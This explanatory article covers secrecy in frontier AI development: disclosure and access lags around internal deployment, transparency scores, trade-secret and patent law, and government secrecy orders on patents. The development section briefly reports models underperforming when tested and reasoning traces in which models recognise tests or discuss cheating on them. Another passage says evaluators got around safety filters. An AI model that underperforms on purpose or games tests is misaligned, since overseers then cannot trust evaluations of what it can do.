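# Secrecy in AI research and development and its effect on how quickly societies can anticipate and respond

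## What AI developers keep secret, and from whom

Secrecy in AI research and development means that governments and the companies that build AI models withhold information about how the models work, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are made by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot build their own copy to check what a company says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists this imbalance of knowledge between developers and outsiders among the main obstacles to managing the technology's risks.

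AI developers keep secrets partly for profit. A company that finds a cheaper way to train a model loses its lead once rivals can copy the method, and trade-secret law protects the method only while the company guards it. Developers also keep secrets for security, because a stolen model or a published weakness can help criminals and hostile states. Sometimes they stay silent to avoid scrutiny that could lead to lawsuits, bad press or new rules. Outsiders often find it hard to tell these motives apart. A company that says nothing about its training data may be protecting its intellectual property, as Bengio and colleagues note, or hiding its use of copyrighted work.

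Secrecy can also shorten or lengthen the time society has to prepare for new AI capabilities. The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft and pass, and hospitals and banks need time to prepare for new kinds of attack. None of them can prepare for a capability they haven't heard of. But a company that keeps a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands may give others the months they need to strengthen their defences.

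### From research idea to public release

A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates the usual course of development. First, a researcher thinks of a way to get more out of the same training data, and a few colleagues find that it works on small models. The company now has an algorithmic secret, which is an unpublished method that makes training or running a model cheaper or better. Perhaps a dozen people know this one.

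Next the company collects and filters data and starts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A job that large is hard to hide completely. If the developer rents its chips, the owner of the data centre can see roughly how much computing power the job uses, even if it learns nothing about the method. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Staff then refine Heron, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

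The tests give people their first real idea of what Heron can do. Employees see the results first, sometimes along with a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices. OpenAI gave one such organisation, METR, access to GPT-5 three weeks before the public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Even the developer's own knowledge is incomplete, because tests can miss dangerous abilities, and in some experiments models have performed worse when tested than in other settings. A capability can therefore exist for a while before anyone inside or outside the company knows about it.

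Employees then start using Heron in their work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that the public can use but that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data for the next model. The broader sense is more useful here, so internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders have access. The internal version can differ a good deal from the public one. Staff may run it without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and may let it change code or launch training runs.

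Outsiders learn very little about a model while only the company's employees use it. A product on the market generates user complaints, academic studies, press coverage and tests by rivals. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal model generates none of these, and conclude that information gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because employees sometimes tell outsiders about their work. In November 2026, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, in an Axios report titled *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. However, the sources were anonymous, and readers cannot check such reports.

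In a limited release, the company lets chosen partners try Heron. Developers call it staged release when they give access to a few users first and more later. At this point the company usually publishes a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. People who are not partners can't check the card's claims for themselves.

Once Heron is released to the public, anyone can probe it, including rivals, who may train their own models on its answers. Much still stays hidden. Unless Heron is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, customers never hold the weights and instead send their requests to servers that the company or its partners control. The company also knows far more than anyone else about what people use Heron for.

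*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and several other participants thought the answer would differ by company. Companies could also release a model before using it to help build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period before such use. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the public to have the model during that wait, for at least 90 days.

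### Disclosure lag and access lag

Suppose Heron's training ends on 1 March, and by then the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software that no public model can find. Employees start using it on 1 April. On 1 July the company gives it to 40 software firms and publishes a system card describing the ability. On 1 October anyone can subscribe.

The disclosure lag is the time from when a capability first exists inside a developer until outsiders have credible information about it. For Heron, that is four months, from 1 March to 1 July. The access lag is the time from internal deployment until outsiders can use the model. For Heron, that is three months for the software firms and six for the public.

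A hospital has three months to repair its systems between the publication of the system card and the public release. It would have had six months if the company had described the ability on 1 April and changed nothing else, and no time if the company had opened Heron to everyone on the day it published the system card. Holding a model back therefore gives defenders time only if they hear about the capability well before attackers can use it.

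This calculation holds only if nobody else obtains the capability first. A thief who copies the weights in May has the capability before the hospital has heard of it, and a rival that releases an equally able model in August cuts the three months to one. The calculation also leaves out harm that starts inside the company, which delaying public access does not prevent. For example, unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

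Real lags are harder to date than Heron's because outsiders seldom learn when a capability first existed, and because evidence varies in how credible it is. A system card is better evidence than an unnamed source, and a test by an outsider is better still. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a rare case with firm dates. Employees had an early version from 24 February 2026 and the company announced the model on 7 April, so the disclosure lag was at least six weeks. The access lag for the general public had no planned end.

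### The kinds of secret and the audiences

| Kind of secret | What it includes | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Training recipes, model designs, ways to run a model cheaply | A rival could skip the experiments and copy the result |
| Model weights | The learned numbers themselves | A thief could run the model and train away its safeguards |
| Training data | Sources, licences, filtering | A rival could imitate the mixture; an author could discover that the company used her book |
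| Computing power | Number of chips, cost, the split between customers and internal research | A rival could infer strategy; a forecaster could estimate what comes next |
| Capabilities | What the model can do, including dangerous things | A defender could prepare; an attacker could learn what to try |
| Incidents | Escapes from test environments, misuse, failed safeguards | A regulator could step in; another developer could look for the same fault |
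| Plans | Coming training runs, release dates, research tasks to hand over to AI | A rival could speed up; a legislature could start work earlier |

Whether a disclosure does harm depends on who receives it. Charnock and colleagues argue that an outside evaluator could use a sudden rise in the share of computing power a company devotes to its own internal models as a sign that AI is taking over more of the company's research, whereas a competitor might race to do the same. They suggest rough summaries for the public and details for regulators and evaluators. Delaney and colleagues make a similar distinction for the measures a company takes against disloyal employees, including any who might steal a model for a foreign government. They want those measures in a confidential annex, because a public account would help such employees.

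Anything an AI company tells the public is also available to rivals and hostile states. A company that wants to keep information from them must therefore also withhold it from voters, journalists and independent researchers, even if it has no objection to their knowing.

Competition is a much weaker reason for keeping secrets from the home government, since a company can inform it in confidence. The remaining reasons are the fears that officials will leak the information or dislike what they read. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can spare a company bad press but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate.

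Some parts of government already know a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-public versions of the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and the two institutes found ways around them. But legislators do not necessarily learn what the testing institutes know. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote after Mills's article appeared that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees. He seems to have been reacting to the same news story that the public had read.

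Other dangerous industries share more with regulators. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors sit on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which file trial protocols before testing on people. Most duties in AI law, by contrast, begin when a company releases a system. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel companies to hand it over.

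### How a model is built and what it can do

Some of the secrets in the table concern how a company builds a model (methods, training data, computing power). Companies treat information about a model's capabilities differently. The best evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The companies revealed least about training data, computing power and what happens to a model after release, but they tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks.

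The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may be because Wan and colleagues changed both the questions and the set of companies between editions. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all let anyone download the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues scored, but the three companies averaged only 30 points. Someone who downloads such a model can test it for as long as they like without finding out what data it was trained on.

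This separation means that a company could, in principle, warn the hospital in the example without helping a rival. The hospital needs to know that Heron can break into its software but has no use for the training recipe, which is what a rival wants most.

In practice, information about what a model can do is not quite independent of information about how it is built. A claim about capabilities is hard to judge without some knowledge of the training data, because a model that has already seen the test questions gets an inflated score. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions. News of a capability also helps competitors a little, since they learn that it is achievable. Test results describe only existing models, so a forecaster estimating what next year's model will do also wants to know how much computing power the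 company is putting into it, which is among the things companies disclose least.

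## Commercial secrecy: trade secrets and what companies publish

Companies have good legal reasons to say little about how they build their models. A company that invents a better training method can apply for a patent or keep the method as a trade secret, and for most AI methods the trade secret is worth more.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent lets an inventor stop everyone else from using an invention, including people who later think of it on their own, usually until 20 years after filing. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing.

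A trade secret needs no application and has no expiry date. Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A European Union directive from the same year sets nearly the same test. The owner can sue a thief or an employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality, but not a rival who discovers the secret independently or reverse-engineers a lawfully obtained product. Protection ends once a leak makes the secret generally known.

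The makers of Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, have found a way to get more out of the same training data. If they apply for a patent, every rival can read the method after 18 months and use it inside its own data centres, where Heron's makers would struggle to detect it. They also may not get the patent. The US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable, and in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) a federal appeals court invalidated patents that applied standard machine learning to television schedules. A new training method has a better chance than those patents did, but the patent office often takes two years or more to decide, and by then Heron's makers may have moved on to something better.

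A data recipe is an even worse fit for patent law, because it consists of sources, filters and proportions that change with every model, and it may contain no single inventive step. Trade-secret law easily covers the recipe, and it can also cover the record of failed experiments, which would save a rival months of work. Reverse engineering threatens Heron's makers less than it threatens a company that sells machines, because customers who use Heron over the internet see its answers but not its training. A rival can copy some of Heron's ability by training its own model on those answers, but this doesn't reveal the recipe.

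Secrecy carries a legal risk because a rival might invent the same method and patent it. American law reduces this risk by giving a defence to companies that began using the invention commercially at least a year before the rival filed for the patent.

The requirement to take reasonable steps pushes companies towards more secrecy than they might otherwise choose. If Heron's makers explain their method to a visiting academic who hasn't agreed to keep it secret, they risk losing their legal protection. So they restrict access to the training code and have staff and outside testers sign confidentiality agreements. Some AI companies have also used contracts that forbid former staff to criticise them. A company can still inform a regulator in confidence, and the 2016 Act protects employees who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law.

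Some of what companies withhold would probably not qualify legally as trade secrets. A company may want to hide an embarrassing failure in a safety test, but the failure is hard to describe as a trade secret if a rival could make no money from knowing about it.

### From open papers to withheld methods

Through much of the 2010s, AI companies often published their methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Google also patented it, but rivals have still built on it. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in 2015, they said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The companies were recruiting from universities, where careers depend on papers, and they had few AI products that a competitor could undercut.

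OpenAI still published a good deal about GPT-3 in 2020. Its paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, or weights), the computing power used and the share of training that each of five datasets supplied, but did not explain where two collections of books came from.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, four months after launching ChatGPT, omitted the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake and that competition was, for the time being, the more pressing reason. The report did include GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks, from which readers could learn a lot about what the model could do.

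Google has also restricted what its researchers publish. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in early 2023 that they could publish their work only after Google had turned it into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and delayed "strategic" ones on generative AI by six months. DeepMind still publishes a great deal of research, but the restrictions fall on the work that rivals would most like to read, so counting its papers would miss the change.

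Companies then began to hide part of what their models write. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, since a rival could train a model on the full text. Google and Anthropic later switched to summaries as well. Outside researchers lose useful evidence as a result, because the full chain may include passages where the model identifies a task as a test or discusses cheating on it, and a summary can leave these out.

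Some companies have also stopped disclosing facts that they once published. Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a Stanford HAI article by the same research team.

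### What companies publish now

Wan and colleagues scored each of the 13 companies on its main model as of May 2025. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and 12 published capability test results. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

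Commercial interest explains much of this pattern. A high score on a capability test attracts customers and investors, whereas publishing a risk could help someone sue the company, as Wan and colleagues point out. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses also disclosed far more than those that sell to consumers. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, and it can refuse to buy until the seller answers its questions.

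Basic facts about the models are scarcer. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for describing their model's size, components or design. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that notable models in 2025 were most commonly released through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding a copy, and that few developers shared their training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that even among 16 notable open-weight releases, none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

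Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the 100 questions that Wan and colleagues asked, saying that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Because the answer was always the same, readers can't tell which items a rival could really use. Google gave more detailed reasons for withholding information. It said that a figure for computing power could help competitors once they combined it with the model's size, its design and a summary of the training data, and that it might also help attackers.

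Google's argument is plausible, even for some facts that look harmless. The electricity used in a training run, for instance, is a fair guide to the computing power used. The argument justifies withholding exact figures, but it is weaker for rough ranges, which would reveal much less.

Companies are especially reluctant to disclose their training data because they fear lawsuits as well as rivals. In 2025, authors who sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books won a $1.5 billion settlement. A developer that lists its sources may give other authors evidence for a similar lawsuit.

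The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary does not always mean a breach. Still, the paper assessed five published summaries, mostly from small open-source teams, and judged four of them adequate, which makes it hard to argue that a company with billions in revenue could not produce one.

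### Scoring transparency

Wan and colleagues' study is the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and award one point for each adequate public answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

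Two researchers score every answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores in 2025 and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft score and can object or supply more information. These responses raised the average score by almost 10 points that year.

The table gives the scores of the six companies that the researchers assessed in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
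|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The averages in the last row cover 10 companies in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025.

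The rise in 2024 is easier to interpret than the fall that followed. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months*, used the same 100 questions and marking standard as in 2023 but collected the answers differently. In 2023 they had searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which the researchers published. Each company revealed new facts on about 16 questions. On computing power, the average score rose from 17% to 51% of the available points. Evidently, companies had withheld some information only because nobody had asked for it.

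In 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and altered the rest, often to make them stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities that it deliberately trained into the model. The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website. When a company declined, the researchers either left it out or wrote the report themselves from public sources. The reports they wrote scored about half as high as those from companies.

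The 17-point drop in the average therefore doesn't measure how much more secretive the industry became. Meta's fall is better evidence of growing secrecy. Meta wrote its own report in both 2024 and 2025, so the loss of cooperation cannot explain why its score halved, and it clearly published less about Llama 4 than about earlier models. OpenAI's fall is harder to interpret, because the company was already withholding GPT-4's size, data and method when it came second in 2023.

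EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models, complained at the time that GPT-4 had earned half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it was made. By 2025 OpenAI scored zero on basic facts about its model. Part of the drop in its score therefore comes from stricter marking, because OpenAI had already been withholding this information for years.

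In 2025, companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and how the models affect society. They had also disclosed little about training data and effects on society in 2023 and 2024. The average company earned 15% of the points for describing its data in 2025, and eight of the 13 earned none. The average for computing power was 26%, and the developers whose models probably used the most disclosed the least. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Ten published nothing on the energy and water used or the carbon emitted in building theirs.

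Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, stated what their model had cost. IBM said $10 million and Writer said $7 million to $8 million. IBM scored 95 points overall, the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of scores that secrecy is mostly a company's choice rather than something the market forces on it.

IBM's example supports that conclusion only in part. It shows that a profitable company can answer nearly every question, but IBM's model was small and cheap compared with a frontier model, and a rival would gain little from learning how it was made. The researchers also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. All five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Companies competing for the lead do seem to face a common pressure toward secrecy,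 even if they have some choice about how much to disclose.

### What a high score is worth

The researchers award a point when a company publishes a specific enough answer, but they do not check whether it is true. Outsiders could often check only with material that companies rarely release. Of the 12 companies that published capability results in 2025, two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. The other ten could have run their tests carelessly, or chosen the set-up that gave the best results, and still earned the point.

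The index also gives every question equal weight. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use and one for disclosing how much computing power it used, although the second fact would help a forecaster far more. EleutherAI calculated that releasing the weights and the training data, which it considers the two most basic kinds of openness, accounted for three points out of 100 in the 2023 edition. It warned that a large company could raise its score by hiring people to write documents, without changing anything else. The critics had an interest in the matter because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model that they thought the index had marked unfairly, or belonged to institutions that had. Their example of GPT-4 still supports the complaint.

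*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges much of this, listing yes-or-no scoring, gaming and "transparency-washing" (publishing a lot to avoid harder questions) among the index's known limitations. It explains that the index counts only public disclosures because everyone benefits from them and anyone can check the scoring. The drawback is that a company gets no credit for telling a regulator about a dangerous capability in confidence, even where this would be more useful than telling the public.

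The index has another gap if the goal is to give society time to prepare. A company could score well on a model that has been on sale for months while disclosing nothing about a stronger one that its employees already use. One of the 100 questions is whether the company has published a roadmap for future models, and nine companies got the point. But the roadmap doesn't have to describe any dangerous ability that the next model has shown in testing.

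### How long a commercial secret lasts

Many commercial secrets in AI do not last long. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who changes companies may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but she will still remember which experiments failed, which makes the rule hard to enforce. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files as he prepared to join OpenAI. It later sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing.

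Gossip also carries information between companies. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck says he often hears about one company from friends at another. He also thinks competition has pushed developers to release models soon after they finish testing them. He estimates that seeing about two and a half months into the future would make him as well informed, on matters useful for AI safety, as working at a leading developer would. This is a guess, although he says company employees he asked gave similar answers.

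A secret of this kind can end when a competitor publishes, as happened with the method behind OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had trained the model to reason by rewarding it for reaching correct answers. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had made a breakthrough in a project called Q*, but gave few details, and OpenAI released o1 ten months later. In January 2025, four months after the release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a paper describing a method that produced similar results, along with the weights of its model. According to Buck, OpenAI had kept quiet about its approach but wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew of it.

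Sometimes several companies hold the same secret. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the result. By then it gave the three companies little advantage over one another, but outsiders trying to predict how fast models would improve did not have it until DeepMind published it.

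The performance of open-weight models also suggests that secret methods give only a short lead. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That figure probably understates the leading companies' lead in knowledge, because many open-weight developers train on the answers of closed models and can catch up in ability without discovering the methods.

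The pressure to release early has limits too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan to offer it to the public, although it did publish test results. Buck expects that a company with a clear lead, perhaps because its own models were speeding up its research, could hold back more.

He is also unusually well placed to hear and judge rumours, because he works in the field and talks to employees of the leading companies all the time. A legislator or a hospital manager has no such contacts and would have trouble telling an accurate rumour from a false one. Rumours mostly reach other AI companies and the researchers around them. They may let a rival copy a training method within months, while the people who have to prepare for the resulting models still know nothing about it.

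Buck thinks outsiders lack more important information than training methods. He would rather know how companies train their models to behave safely, what goes wrong when they do and how managers respond. The leading developers publish very little, for example, about how they shape a model's character. A company may treat that work as commercially sensitive because it improves the product. Outside researchers then cannot look for faults in it, and other developers may repeat mistakes that someone has already found.

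## Secrecy orders on patent applications

Companies choose to keep trade secrets, but the United States government can also force secrecy on inventors who were ready to publish. A secrecy order forbids a patent applicant to disclose an invention and suspends the patent. More than 6,000 are in force. Economists have used these orders to measure how secrecy affects research by comparing suppressed inventions with similar ones that the patent office published at the usual time.

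Congress first authorized secrecy orders near the end of the First World War, revived that authority in July 1940, and made it permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that lawmakers faced a deadline because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime powers and released the inventions still under secrecy orders.

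### From filing to secrecy order

Suppose Heron's makers decide to patent their training method after all. Their application first goes to a group at the patent office that screens every new filing for possible threats to national security. The group uses the Patent Security Category Review List, which sets out the kinds of invention that defence agencies want to see.

Heron's makers can't find out whether their method is on the list, because the government keeps the current edition classified. It released the 2009 edition with almost everything blacked out, so the most recent one the public can read dates from 1971. The Federation of American Scientists includes a copy in *Invention Secrecy*, its online collection of documents on the subject. The 1971 edition lists chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats, and one entry covers any weapons system whose components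 would produce "a unique result or results".

The Act requires less for a referral than for a secrecy order. If the government doesn't own the invention, the patent office refers the application to defence agencies when it thinks publication *might* harm national security. The agencies then decide whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Act does not define that phrase or require anyone to weigh the harm to security against the harm to the inventor or other researchers.

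Once an agency head reaches that opinion, the patent office must issue the order and withhold both the application and the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). If the inventor has applied for international protection, the office also stops the application from leaving the country. Inventors cannot easily avoid this review by filing abroad first, because American law requires them to get a licence or wait six months before seeking a foreign patent on something they invented in the United States.

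The office uses three types of order:

- Type 1 covers technology under export control. The applicant can still disclose the invention at home for legitimate business and can apply for patents in certain friendly countries.
- Type 2 covers classified inventions, and the applicant must store the papers securely and share them only with people cleared to see them.
- Type 3 is the general order for everything else, and it forbids disclosure to anyone without permission.

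Anyone who breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the patent. The order applies to the applicant and to other people who know about the invention. Patent examiners continue to assess the application while the order is in force, but they do not grant the patent.

### Renewal, appeal and compensation

An order lasts for one year, but the agency that asked for it can renew it any number of times, and some orders last for decades. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported that an inventor who applied in April 1989 for a patent on a system for aiming lasers received it in June 2015. A patent granted 26 years after the application may be worth very little. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked the patent office whether any of the inventions released from secrecy orders in 2018 had since received patents, and the office had no record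 of one.

An applicant who objects can ask the patent office to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks these appeals rarely have much chance, because the applicant may not know why the agency objected and so has little to argue against. Hansen (2026), a practising patent attorney, points out in the video *Your patent sucks* that an inventor cannot simply ask a court to lift the order.

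The Act allows inventors to claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, and to sue if the agency refuses or offers too little. However, they have to prove what they lost, which is difficult when the invention never reached the market. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic are among the few private inventors who have received any money over secrecy orders. They sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the following year for $63,000. Their claim that the government had violated their right to free speech failed because the orders had ended by then, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016).

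The same difficulty could stop other inventors from testing the Act in court. American judges are very reluctant to let the government forbid speech in advance, even for national security, and Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional. But an agency can lift an order once someone sues, and the inventor may then lose standing to continue. Nestor wants courts to let such cases go on after the order ends.

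### The Milwaukee cipher

Inventors sometimes get a secrecy order lifted by complaining in public. In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a device he had designed for encrypting data. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and protects communications, requested a secrecy order, which Davida received in April 1978. He could no longer discuss his work with colleagues without risking prison.

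The university's chancellor protested publicly, newspapers covered the story, and the government lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later attributed the order to a bureaucratic mistake. A group of inventors in Seattle had received an order in the same month as the university's, for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. They had no university to support them, and the government did not lift their order until October.

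The secrecy order in the Davida case lasted only about two months, which is encouraging. But Davida had an employer who was willing to protest and a subject that journalists found interesting. An inventor working alone on something obscure would have had neither advantage. The review process, which exists partly to protect applicants from unnecessary secrecy, also failed to catch the mistake before the order went out.

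### Britain and Japan

Britain's law gives officials slightly wider grounds for secrecy. Under the Patents Act 1977, the patent office can block publication of an application containing information that might harm national security or public safety. The Secretary of State must reconsider a national security order within nine months of filing and at least once a year afterwards. Disclosure again carries a penalty of up to two years in prison. Compensation for hardship is at the government's discretion, so a British inventor has an even weaker claim than an American one.

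British residents used to need permission to file any patent application abroad first. Since 2005 they have needed it only for applications that contain information about military technology or other information that could harm national security or public safety. The change spares most inventors the paperwork, but inventors must now judge for themselves whether their invention is sensitive.

Japan had no comparable system for its own inventors' patents for most of the post-war period, and introduced one in May 2024 under its Economic Security Promotion Act. The government published a list of 25 fields of technology in which applications can be kept secret. The patent office has three months to pick out applications in those fields, and the Cabinet Office then decides which to keep secret. It has to consider the effect on industry as well as the danger to security. Before making an order,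 it tells the applicant which invention it is concerned about, and the applicant can still withdraw the application.

The public list is the most useful difference from the American system. It includes autonomous control technology related to weapons, so a Japanese company working on AI for drones knows that the government may intervene. Foreign governments can presumably also use the list to learn which fields Japan considers sensitive, though they could have guessed most of what its 25 broad headings reveal.

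Countries also enforce one another's secrecy. The United States has agreements on secret patent applications with Britain (since 1953), Japan (since 1956) and more than a dozen other countries. In fiscal 2024 the American patent office issued nine orders on inventions of foreign origin.

### How many orders there are

The table gives the patent office's figures, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September. "John Doe" orders are new orders on private inventors who neither work for the government nor have a contract with it.

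| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | John Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Hansen gives 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. These numbers are provisional because he names no source and the patent office's published figures stop at 2024, but they are plausible, since they would mean a net increase of 72 orders over 2024.

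*Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007), from the Federation of American Scientists, reported 5,002 secrecy orders in effect. The total has since grown fairly steadily, to 6,471 in 2024, mainly because agencies lift few old orders. New orders have risen much faster, and almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. Orders on classified inventions, excluding the foreign ones, rose from 8 to 94.

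The cause of the jump is unclear. The armed forces may have paid for more sensitive research or begun requesting orders on inventions they would previously have let through. There were no John Doe orders, which suggests that the increase came from the government's own laboratories and contractors.

Secrecy orders are still rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership While* (2025) puts them at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which fits the figures for 2020 but is much too low for 2024. Even in 2024, the patent office issued only about one order for every 1,700 applications, compared with about one in 25 during the Second World War.

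### What happened to the suppressed inventions

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a wartime programme of secrecy orders that suppressed more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields from radar and cryptography to synthetic rubber. Most of the orders ended on 30 November 1945. By the end of that year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions, which Gross left out of his analysis.

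He first looked at how the orders affected the companies that received them, comparing each company's patents before and after the war by the share of its wartime applications that the government had suppressed. Companies with high rates of suppression tended to leave the affected fields. A company whose applications in a field had all been suppressed was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the first five years after the war than a company with almost none suppressed. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

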